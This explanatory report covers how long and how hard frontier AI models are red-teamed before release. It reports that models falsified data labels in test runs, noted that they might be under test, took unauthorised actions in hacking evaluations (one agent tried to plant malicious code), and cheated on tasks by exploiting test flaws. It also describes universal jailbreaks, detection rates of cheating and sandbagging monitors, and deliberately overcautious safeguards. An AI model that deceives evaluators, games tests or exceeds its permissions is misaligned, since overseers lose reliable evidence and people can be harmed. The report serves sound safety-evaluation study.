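# How long AI models are red-teamed before release, and how much testers can try

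## What is being measured: days, people, hours, attempts and compute

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Before releasing a large AI model, developers have employees, outside experts and other AI systems try to make it produce what its safeguards should prevent, such as help with a weapon or working code for breaking into a computer system. These testers have limited time and a limited number of attempts. The testing window, which runs from a tester's first access to the model until the end of the tester's work on it, may last days or months. Once the model is public, anyone with an account can keep trying to get around its safeguards.

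OpenAI has had outsiders red-team its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Most of what the public knows about this work comes from system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

Some testers explore what a model can do. Others look for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The most serious kind is the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker doesn't need a new method for each request. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden hacking content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest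 models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Who tests, and on what

A developer's own staff usually test a model first, because they see the early results and know which new abilities to expect. External testers may be scientists or lawyers with knowledge the developer lacks, academic groups, firms that sell red teaming, or entrants in a public contest. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 external testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. For o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, OpenAI (2024) used its standing network of individual testers, the security firm Gray Swan, the research groups Apollo Research and METR, and the US and UK government institutes.

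These people often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version the developer releases. Ahmad and colleagues describe what each stage of access is useful for. A checkpoint without safeguards gives an early indication of what the model might do for someone who bypassed them, but it tends to be awkward to use and may understate the final model's abilities. A checkpoint with some safeguards, such as trained refusals, lets testers attack those refusals. Closer to release, testers can attack the model together with the filters around it, though the monitoring and enforcement that real accounts face may still be missing. Testers can work with exactly what users get only after release, when the public already has access.

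Testers red-teamed GPT-4o in four phases. Ten testers started with early checkpoints that allowed only one exchange per conversation, and in the last phase testers used the full iPhone app.

How testers access a model matters as much as which version they test. In a chat window, a tester sees what a customer would see and works at typing speed, while a programming interface lets the tester send inputs from a script. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how four private red-teaming firms tested the model, released in September 2026, through a special interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. An hour with that feedback is more useful to an attacker than an hour with the public product, where a blocked request reveals little.

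### What counts as a finding

OpenAI asks testers to record the input, the model's answer, the kind of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. The developer then decides whether the answer broke one of its policies, though sometimes no policy covers the case. Testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI's impersonation rules covered this behavior only loosely, but the company built safeguards and a new test to address it.

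Red-teaming campaigns define a successful attack differently. OpenAI entered o1 in a public contest run by Gray Swan, where an attack on the rules about violence or self-harm succeeded if OpenAI's automatic content filter scored the answer at 0.8 or higher. By that standard, 6% of the text attacks that contestants submitted against o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for the older GPT-4o. After reviewing the data, OpenAI attributed the higher rate to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers when it failed to refuse, so more of them reached the threshold.

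The four firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra faced a much stricter test. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block and leave the model able to do the forbidden task competently. For hacking, OpenAI checked competence with a benchmark of software exploits. The firms found no jailbreak that met both conditions. A contest entrant who got o1 to write one lurid paragraph scored a success, but that would not have counted in this test.

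Testers report their findings to developers in several forms. Google DeepMind's report on the image generator *Imagen 3* (2024) describes outside groups that choose their own methods, write their reports independently, and hand over the raw inputs and outputs with their analysis. OpenAI asks the firms it hires for complete records of each attack, so that its engineers can reproduce it and fix the weakness. A finding may also lead to a broader change in the model's behaviour. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, OpenAI adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests because their resistance to jailbreaks had slipped, according to Mowshowitz (2026), who cites the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

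Many red-teaming findings become automatic tests for later models. OpenAI tested deep research, a web-browsing agent, on the hardest examples that testers had found while attacking the earlier o3-mini. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that o3-mini scored lowest of all the models on this set, as expected, since testers had chosen examples that broke it.

Developers publish only some details of their red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues write that a developer might choose to disclose the versions tested, the dates, the testers' backgrounds, or a few examples that influenced a decision.

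### Six measures of effort

Developers and testers describe how hard they tried in at least six units.

- Calendar days of access count the length of the testing window. They are simple to state, but GPT-4o's testers worked on a series of snapshots, so any one version had fewer days than the campaign as a whole.
- Working days leave out weekends, holidays and days when a tester had access but no time. A window that opens on a Friday and closes on the Sunday of the following week lasts ten calendar days and holds six working days.
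- The number of testers is a count of heads. Someone who looked in for an afternoon adds as much to it as someone who stayed for a month.
- Person-hours add up the time: one person-hour is one hour of work by one tester. A hundred people giving five hours each and one person working full time for twelve and a half weeks both come to 500.
- Attempts, or queries, count inputs sent to the model, each with its answer. The unit is elastic in practice. In OpenAI's hacking tests of o1 a single attempt could run to 60 rounds of tool use.
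- Compute measures the machine work, in hours of processor time or in tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of one) in which developers count model use.

The GPT-6 Astra card measures some of the testing in compute, estimating that one portion of OpenAI's automated attacks on the model took 200,000 GPU-hours. Each GPU-hour is an hour's work by one Nvidia A100 chip or its equivalent. The figure doesn't show how long the attacks lasted, since a thousand such chips would finish in a little over eight days and ten thousand in less than one. It also leaves out the compute used by the attacking programs, because OpenAI counted only the work of the model under attack. For GPT-5.6, the previous generation, OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU-hours spent on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the Astra figure covers only part of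 the effort and OpenAI says its newer attack programs get more out of each hour.

There is no fixed way to convert one of these measures into another. For example, suppose 100 testers each work five hours over two weeks and send 20 attempts an hour. Together they make 10,000 attempts. If one engineer instead spends a working day writing a script that sends 1,000 attempts a minute, the script makes 10,000 attempts in ten minutes.

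| Measure | 100 testers | One engineer with a script |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 14 | 1 |
| Working days | 10 | 1 |
| Testers | 100 | 1 |
| Person-hours | 500 | 8 |
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens | 30 million (3,000 per attempt, because each carries the conversation so far) | 5 million (500 per attempt) |

The two efforts involved the same number of attempts, but the testers used six times as many tokens and over sixty times as many person-hours. None of these ratios measures what happens between attempts, which is the real difference between the two efforts. In the three minutes between attempts, a tester reads the answer, notices that the model gave way slightly on one point, and follows it up. Testers also draw on their own expertise, so a chemist will try things that would not occur to a lawyer. The script sends 10,000 variations of ideas its author had before running it.

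The testers' advantage is smaller than their number suggests, because many of the hundred will start with the same well-known tricks. Deep research's testers, for instance, used role-play, euphemism and deliberate misspelling. If 60 people spend their first hour on those, the campaign has used 60 person-hours to find something close to what one person would have found.

The columns also don't divide neatly into people and machines. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, is much more than a script, and the automated attackers in the Astra tests can read an answer and change strategy over several turns. Such programs try new approaches as well as repeat old ones. Counts of attempts and GPU-hours don't measure how widely they explore, which depends on their training.

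Money may offer a common unit, because a specialist's hour and a processor's hour both have a price. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, used it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to compare four models under identical conditions. Reliable jailbreaks for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares expert effort instead, and gives a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart for certain kinds of malicious request. These figures measure the effort a successful attack needed, whereas the testers and hours listed in a system card measure the effort spent, whether or not it found anything. A reader who wants to know how safe a model is will usually learn more from the first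 kind of figure, though it holds only for the attackers who took part and the methods they had.

### Repeating an attack and finding a new one

The rest of this report is about two questions: how likely a known type of attack is to succeed if someone keeps repeating it, and how many types of weakness are still undiscovered.

Attempts are the natural unit for the question about repetition. If an attack works once in a thousand tries, a tester who sends it 100 times will probably see it fail every time and rule it out, while the engineer's script, sending it 10,000 times, should succeed about ten times. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra against adaptive attackers account for this by counting a budget of *n* attempts as a pass only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. The contest figure for o1 is harder to interpret because it pools every submission. Six per cent could mean that hundreds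 of people copied one good trick or that hundreds of different tricks each worked once, and a developer would respond to those very differently.

Repeating the same attack another 10,000 times does almost nothing to reveal unknown weaknesses. It helps more to have testers with different training, methods that nobody has tried on the model, and time to follow up odd answers. More effort helps to the extent that it produces more distinct ideas. Findings also differ in importance. A universal jailbreak is one entry in a list of weaknesses, but it gets past the model's safeguards across a whole domain.

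The GPT-6 Astra card separates re-running known attacks from searching for new ones more clearly than most descriptions of red teaming do. OpenAI re-ran known jailbreaks and found no material regressions. It then tried systematic variations on established attacks against its benchmark of software exploits, and none succeeded. Its automated searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that these tests missed. Those jailbreaks elicited help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added safeguards against them.

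The four outside firms reported no qualifying jailbreak in the same model. The card does not settle why their results differ from OpenAI's. One possible reason is that the firms had to meet the strict test of competence described above. Another is that OpenAI's searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders do not see. Interpreting a report of no jailbreaks therefore requires knowing what access the tester had and what counted as a success.

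High scores against known attacks also need careful interpretation. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of adversarial requests about high-risk biology, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. Much of that gap is real progress, since OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to resist such attacks, and half the requests came from an attacking program that it had kept out of the training. But the requests were written to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them, much as o3-mini did on its own worst cases. An attacker who sets out to defeat Astra will write different requests. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

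## How long testers have had, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Developers often name the outsiders who tested a model but seldom publish the dates. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the fullest public list of testing windows, running from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to research how long outside testers had access, then spot-checked and corrected its findings. Most entries quote the sentence they depend on, and Chen advises readers who need verified figures to check the original sources.

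The table below lists Chen's entries in order of release, plus two rows for September 2026 from other sources. METR measures how well models work on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio studies biological risks. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, and US CAISI is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A dash means the source in the last column gives no date or length.

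| Model | Release | Tester | First access | Last day of work | Stated length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | – (recruiting began August 2022) | – | – | Chen, from the system card |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Google's outside testing groups | – | – | "A number of weeks" | Chen, from the technical report |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red teamers | Early March 2024 | Late June 2024 | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | Chen, from the system card |
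| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August | 9 September | 12 days | Chen, from METR's report |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | 9 September | 6 days | Chen, from METR's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | – | – | Most work in one week | Chen, from METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | – | – | 7 days | Chen, from the system card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | – | – | 15 days, or three weeks | Chen, from the system card and METR's report |
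| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | 1 August (preliminary results) | Three weeks | Chen, from METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September | – | Less than a week | Chen, from the system card and a research paper |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | – | – | Less than a week | Chen, from a research paper |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 4 November | 14 November (preliminary findings) | Two weeks | Chen, from METR's report |
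| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 13 November | – | 8 days | Chen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | US CAISI | – | – | One week | Chen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | – | 3 working days | Chen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | US CAISI | – | – | One week | Chen, from the system card |
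| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January | – | – | Chen, from the system card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | 9 April | 8 days | Chen, from the system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | – | None | Ticong |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | – | – | 3 days | OpenAI |

The rows up to GPT-4o cover whole campaigns. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The system card doesn't state when any of them first used the model, so they had at most about seven months with it before release. Red teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before launch and continuing for roughly six weeks after it. Google's outside groups had a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for a "number of weeks". Chen dates the release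 to the same month, so some of that time probably came after it.

From o1 onward, each row covers one organisation, and the stated lengths run from three days to about three weeks.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

The testing windows start from different events. GPT-4's row starts when OpenAI began looking for testers, GPT-4o's when testers got the first snapshot, and Opus 4.5's when the UK institute began its tests. A tester may also receive a model some time before testing it. Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on a Saturday, twelve days before the release, and another on the following Monday. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than those dates suggest, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

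The testing windows also end at different events. METR gave preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the release, and it is unclear whether it kept its access until the release. METR reported preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten days after the first checkpoint but describes the evaluation as taking two weeks, so it may have kept working after it reported.

Chen does not count testing days consistently. He counts METR's access to o1-preview, from 3 to 9 September, as six days, and SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, as eight. The two windows are seven and eight days long if the first and last days both count, or six and seven if only one of them does.

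Whether a count includes weekends makes a bigger difference. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 began on a Thursday, so if they were calendar days, only six were working days. The institute then had three working days with Opus 4.6. In that case its time fell by half, a smaller drop than "eight days" and "three days" suggest. Working days may also explain the two figures for o3. OpenAI reported 15 days in the system card, while METR wrote of "only three weeks", which contain 15 working days.

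The time testers have access to a model can also differ from the time they spend working on it. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days red teaming it. It may have spent the remaining days on other tests or on none. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week.

Several groups may test the same model for different periods, so one group's time can understate the total. METR spent three weeks studying how well GPT-5 works on its own. Meanwhile, more than 70 experts from Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks attacking it across multiple checkpoints. Another red team spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Chen cautions that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent third party, but its testing still counts toward the total.

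Chen's table omits the many models whose testers or developer gave no duration, and he warns that the remaining ones may not represent the industry. The missing testing periods could have been longer or shorter. Outside reviewers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days.

Google has said that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after releasing the model on 25 March 2025, which left the institute no time to test it before the public could use it. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise it had made at an AI safety summit. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they objected to a late and thin safety report and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as UK AISI had taken part in testing. Google replied that its models, including Gemini 2.5,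 undergo checks by UK AISI and other outside testers. That can be true even though UK AISI received the model after release, so a general statement about testing may not show whether a tester had any time before release.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Much of the public argument about testing time goes back to a Financial Times story published on 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They described the process as less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for reducing risks.

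GPT-4's testers, by comparison, had up to six months. One person told the paper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes another person, who was testing OpenAI's models at the time, as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." It puts the new testing windows at days, sometimes less than a week.

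The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two more specific complaints from the sources. The first concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised material. Testers can fine-tune a model on biology data, for example, to estimate what a determined misuser might get out of it. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind, which need custom datasets and outside experts, but the Financial Times reported that the company had run them only on older and less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, included a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

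The other complaint was about testing checkpoints and then releasing something else. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice.

OpenAI disputed the overall account. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It also said that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. About a week later, a spokesperson suggested it wasn't fair to describe the testing as reduced.

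Chen's list allows a partial check of both sides' accounts. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, about two months before the story, which fits "just days". It then had longer with o3, either 15 days or three weeks. But the eight people included or spoke for OpenAI's own staff, and nobody has published how long those staff had with each model. Other teams may have had much less time with o3 than METR did.

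The claim about GPT-4's two months matters most for judging short tests. No single organisation in the table has had two months with a model since then, so if dangerous abilities still took that long to surface, every later outside tester listed would have stopped too early.

Such abilities may no longer take two months to find. GPT-4's testers had an unfamiliar kind of model and few ready-made tests, while later testers start with years of accumulated attacks and benchmarks. The claim also comes from one anonymous person, and the published accounts don't identify the abilities or explain why finding them took two months. The abilities might have appeared only in a later checkpoint, in which case more time with the earlier one would not have helped. Still, OpenAI's answer about automation doesn't fully address the problem, because automated tests run known checks faster, and the GPT-4 example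 concerns something people had not yet thought to check.

GPT-4o shows that a long red-teaming campaign can still end in a rush. Red teamers had worked on snapshots of the model for about ten weeks by the time it launched. But according to a separate 2024 report, which Windows Central also describes, OpenAI's safety team had little time to test the model, and the company sent out invitations to the launch party before the team had run its tests. One person involved said, "We basically failed at the process." Both accounts can be true, because outsiders can spend weeks with early versions while the staff who must assess the near-final model get very little time. That last stage may be the most important, and the total length of a campaign doesn't show how short it was.

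Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. City AM noted that UK and US companies had signed only voluntary commitments to let outside institutes run limited tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the other models of 2026

Chen's list ends with GPT-5.5, so it has no entries for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and its successors, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of the model. On two of those days, it could run large numbers of tests on a checkpoint whose written reasoning it could read.

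In that time, Apollo ran 30,000 tests in one of its six settings, where Astra took part in simulated research on the welfare of AI models and Apollo watched for falsified data. Apollo found false labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of another 20,000 whose instructions explained the harm that false data would do. Earlier testers could not have read 30,000 conversations in three days, which supports OpenAI's argument that automation makes up for some lost time.

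But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much OpenAI's settings let it think, Astra remarked in its reasoning that it might be under test. Because of this awareness and the limited testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's safety. Apollo would have needed time to design tests that seemed more realistic to the model, because more runs of the same task could not fix the problem.

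UK AISI also reported that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It ran four sets of short tests on traits that could make Astra harder to monitor, such as its ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning and to control what its written reasoning contains. These did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors. The institute could not complete the longer tests, in which the model works through a task with tools. The OpenAI card gives no dates or durations for SecureBio, for the security firm Irregular, or for the four private firms that attacked the safeguards.

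Some tests of the newest models also take longer to run. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a widely used web browser without human guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours on a build that lacked some of the released product's protections, and adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. A tester with three days could have run this sequence once, with little time left to study it, though several copies could run in parallel.

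For other recent models, it is easier to find out who the testers were than how long they had. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR reported on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2. The GPT-6.2 system card includes findings from UK AISI. In December 2025, Google DeepMind listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside testers for models including Gemini 3.

Limited releases have also made it harder to say when a testing window closes. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, at the US government's request, and continued testing during it. SecureBio assessed the biology safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after that limited release but before general availability, although its report is titled *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Limited releases can give testers more time before the wider public gets a model, so measuring only to the first release may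 make recent testing windows look too short.

Testing may continue after a full release as well. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after it released GPT-6.2. The models attacked a simulated company network that the institute had built with no deliberate way in, and both Astra models solved it. The publication date doesn't show when the institute did the work.

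UK AISI got no time to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release because the company declined to let it, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

A rushed schedule probably had little to do with Anthropic keeping Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release. Only selected US organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.1 but has fewer restrictions on biology and hacking. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), UK AISI had reported a few weeks earlier that models in its hacking tests took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by the earlier Mythos 5. One agent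 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its controls. But UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to US organisations, and Ticong doesn't settle why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently. The British government said that the institute still works closely with Anthropic.

The "none" in the table applies to only one tester. Anthropic reports in its system card of 1 September 2026 that METR carried out an external evaluation of the same model.

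### Whether the time is shrinking

Fifteen rows from o1 onward give a length for the testing. The median is seven days, and none is longer than about three weeks. On first reading, the lengths seem to fall further over this period. Three of the six from September 2024 to August 2025 are 12 days or more, while only one of the nine for later models exceeds eight days.

Most of this apparent fall comes from a change in who did the testing. METR had all six of the earlier windows but only one of the later nine, and that one, two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was the longest of the nine. UK AISI, US CAISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio had the other eight. These groups ask different questions, and all six stated windows for the two government institutes and Apollo in 2025 and early 2026 were for Anthropic's models. The table can't separate the effect of the year from the effects of the tester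 and the developer.

METR's testing time with OpenAI's models grew from 6 days with o1-preview in September 2024 to 7 with GPT-4.5, 15 days or three weeks with o3, and three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is the longest series for one tester and one developer, and it doesn't show a steady decline. The Financial Times story appeared after METR's GPT-4.5 test and days before the release of o3, when METR's longer testing period with o3 had already begun.

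UK AISI's testing time with Anthropic's models shrank overall instead. It had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". These figures are the best evidence of a recent decline, but they cover only four models and omit Mythos 5, which the institute tested between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1. The absence of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1 probably reflects a decision about access rather than about time.

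The published record may be biased in two directions. Testers have more reason to mention how long they had when the time limited their results, as Apollo and UK AISI did with Astra, and this would make published windows shorter than typical ones. But a developer who gave outsiders no access has no window to publish, and leaving out such cases makes the record overstate how much time testers get. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger.

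The evidence for a drop after GPT-4 is stronger, though the published documents alone don't prove it. GPT-4's seven months aren't directly comparable with METR's six days on o1-preview, because they cover a whole campaign, counted from recruitment, rather than one group's testing. OpenAI also had a network of individual testers working on o1, whom METR's dates don't cover. The case for a real drop depends mostly on the people who spoke to the Financial Times, since they compared the time testers were given. Their account fits the table, where no later window for one organisation comes close to six months. The evidence best fits one large fall of uncertain size between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2024, followed by windows of roughly one to three weeks without a clear trend. The three-day windows of 2026 may be the start of a second fall, but two cases are too few to establish one.

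Release schedules make a return to GPT-4's six months of testing unlikely. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is dated 9 June, the system card for Fable 5.1 came 84 days later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed 69 days after that. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A six-month test that began when Fable 5 came out would still have been running when Fable 5.2 came out, 153 days later.

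Developers can respond by testing in the open or by restricting what a model does until they know more. Anthropic restricted Fable 5. It made the safeguards overcautious so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The safeguards send certain queries, such as some on hacking and biology, to a weaker model, which Anthropic expected to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. This reduces the harm from weaknesses that testers have missed, provided the safeguards hold, but testers also need time to find out how well they hold.

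Frequent releases may also reduce the amount of new testing each model needs. Fable 5.2 is an upgrade of a model that outsiders had already examined, and the four firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra had worked on several of OpenAI's earlier launches. OpenAI argues that returning testers know its policies and safeguards and improve their attacks from one launch to the next. A week of testing may therefore accomplish more on a familiar model than on a new one. This argument is weaker when a model is much more capable than the last one, as Astra was. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest risk level for hacking, and Apollo had three days with it.

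## Where the days of a short testing period go

Testers who have a model for one week attack it for only part of that week. They first have to get their access working, adapt their tools to the new model and learn how it tends to fail. After the attacks they read the transcripts (the records of what the model wrote and did), confirm their findings and write a report. The developer may then fix a weakness and ask them to try again.

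METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, are the best-documented example. METR measured what the model could do by itself and did not attack its safeguards, but red teams go through much the same steps, with attacks in place of tasks. METR published these dates:

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| Wednesday 5 | METR gets a second connection that also shows the model's written reasoning, and sends OpenAI a list of questions about the model |
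| Friday 7 | METR gets another checkpoint |
| Monday 10 | OpenAI answers the most important questions |
| Tuesday 11 | OpenAI tells METR that Friday's checkpoint is the final one |
| Wednesday 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and advises METR to re-run its tests |
| Friday 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report for review |

METR collected all its published results after Wednesday's warning, except those it says came from the early checkpoint. It therefore restarted its main measurements on the ninth day, two days before it sent the preliminary report. It may have finished some runs after sending the report, since it describes the evaluation as taking two weeks.

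### Setting up

Testers got access to Codex-Max in pieces. The connection that showed the model's reasoning lacked "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of what testers send. That matters to testers whose tasks lose their value if they leak into a later model's training. Contracts and security checks can also take time. To shorten these steps, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers and testers follow shared standards, so that they have fewer terms to negotiate, and that developers appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation.

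Testers then have to adapt their tools. METR runs models inside a scaffold, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's interface for Codex-Max lacked an option that METR's scaffold relied on for generating several answers at once, so each step used more tokens. METR raised its limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever allowed, and found that the model gained little beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, but the model did much worse in it. Infrastructure problems kept METR from finishing an exact comparison of the two scaffolds on identical tasks.

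This work takes less time when the developer and tester have done it before. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint as well as a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. OpenAI also updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire, so neither side had to start from scratch.

Learning how a model fails is harder to speed up, partly because testers also have to find the faults in their own tests. METR staff read through many of the runs in which an early Codex-Max checkpoint had failed. Some had failed because the task's instructions were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model did not have. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Excluding the seven faulty tasks METR found raised the model's time horizon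 from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

The early checkpoint made this review possible. METR had to repeat its main measurements, but it had already used the first week to find faults that would have affected them.

### Running the tests and judging the results

Automation helps most with running tests. A script can start hundreds of attempts at once, as far as rate limits allow, and keep going overnight. But running attempts in parallel does not shorten any one of them. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to break into a web browser, and someone had to wait for the result before planning the next test.

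Automated tools also reduce how much testers have to read. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 of Codex-Max's runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test to get a passing score. The monitor flagged 27 runs, so staff read only those and decided that 14 were real cheating.

When METR counted these 14 runs as failures, the model's time horizon fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. If staff had trusted the monitor without checking, they would have marked down 13 runs that involved no cheating and missed any cheating the monitor overlooked. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating from other models. In another test, it caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about deliberate underperformance, so a model that hid its abilities would have had a better chance of getting past it. METR (2026) has since improved its monitors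 for both problems.

Judging what the transcripts mean is still slow, and it can greatly change the result, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

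METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Rerunning the same tasks would have produced more disputed results. METR would have needed to fix the tasks so that the model could not exploit them, and perhaps to reword the instructions, which it suspects also affect how often models cheat.

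Writing and reviewing the report takes time. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both of these reports before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but a tester who wants to publish by release day still has to finish early enough for the company to read the draft.

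### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

METR had more time with GPT-5 than with Codex-Max. According to Chen, it received the first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August, a period of 17 working days counting both dates. OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August, which left only three full working days in between to act on a serious finding.

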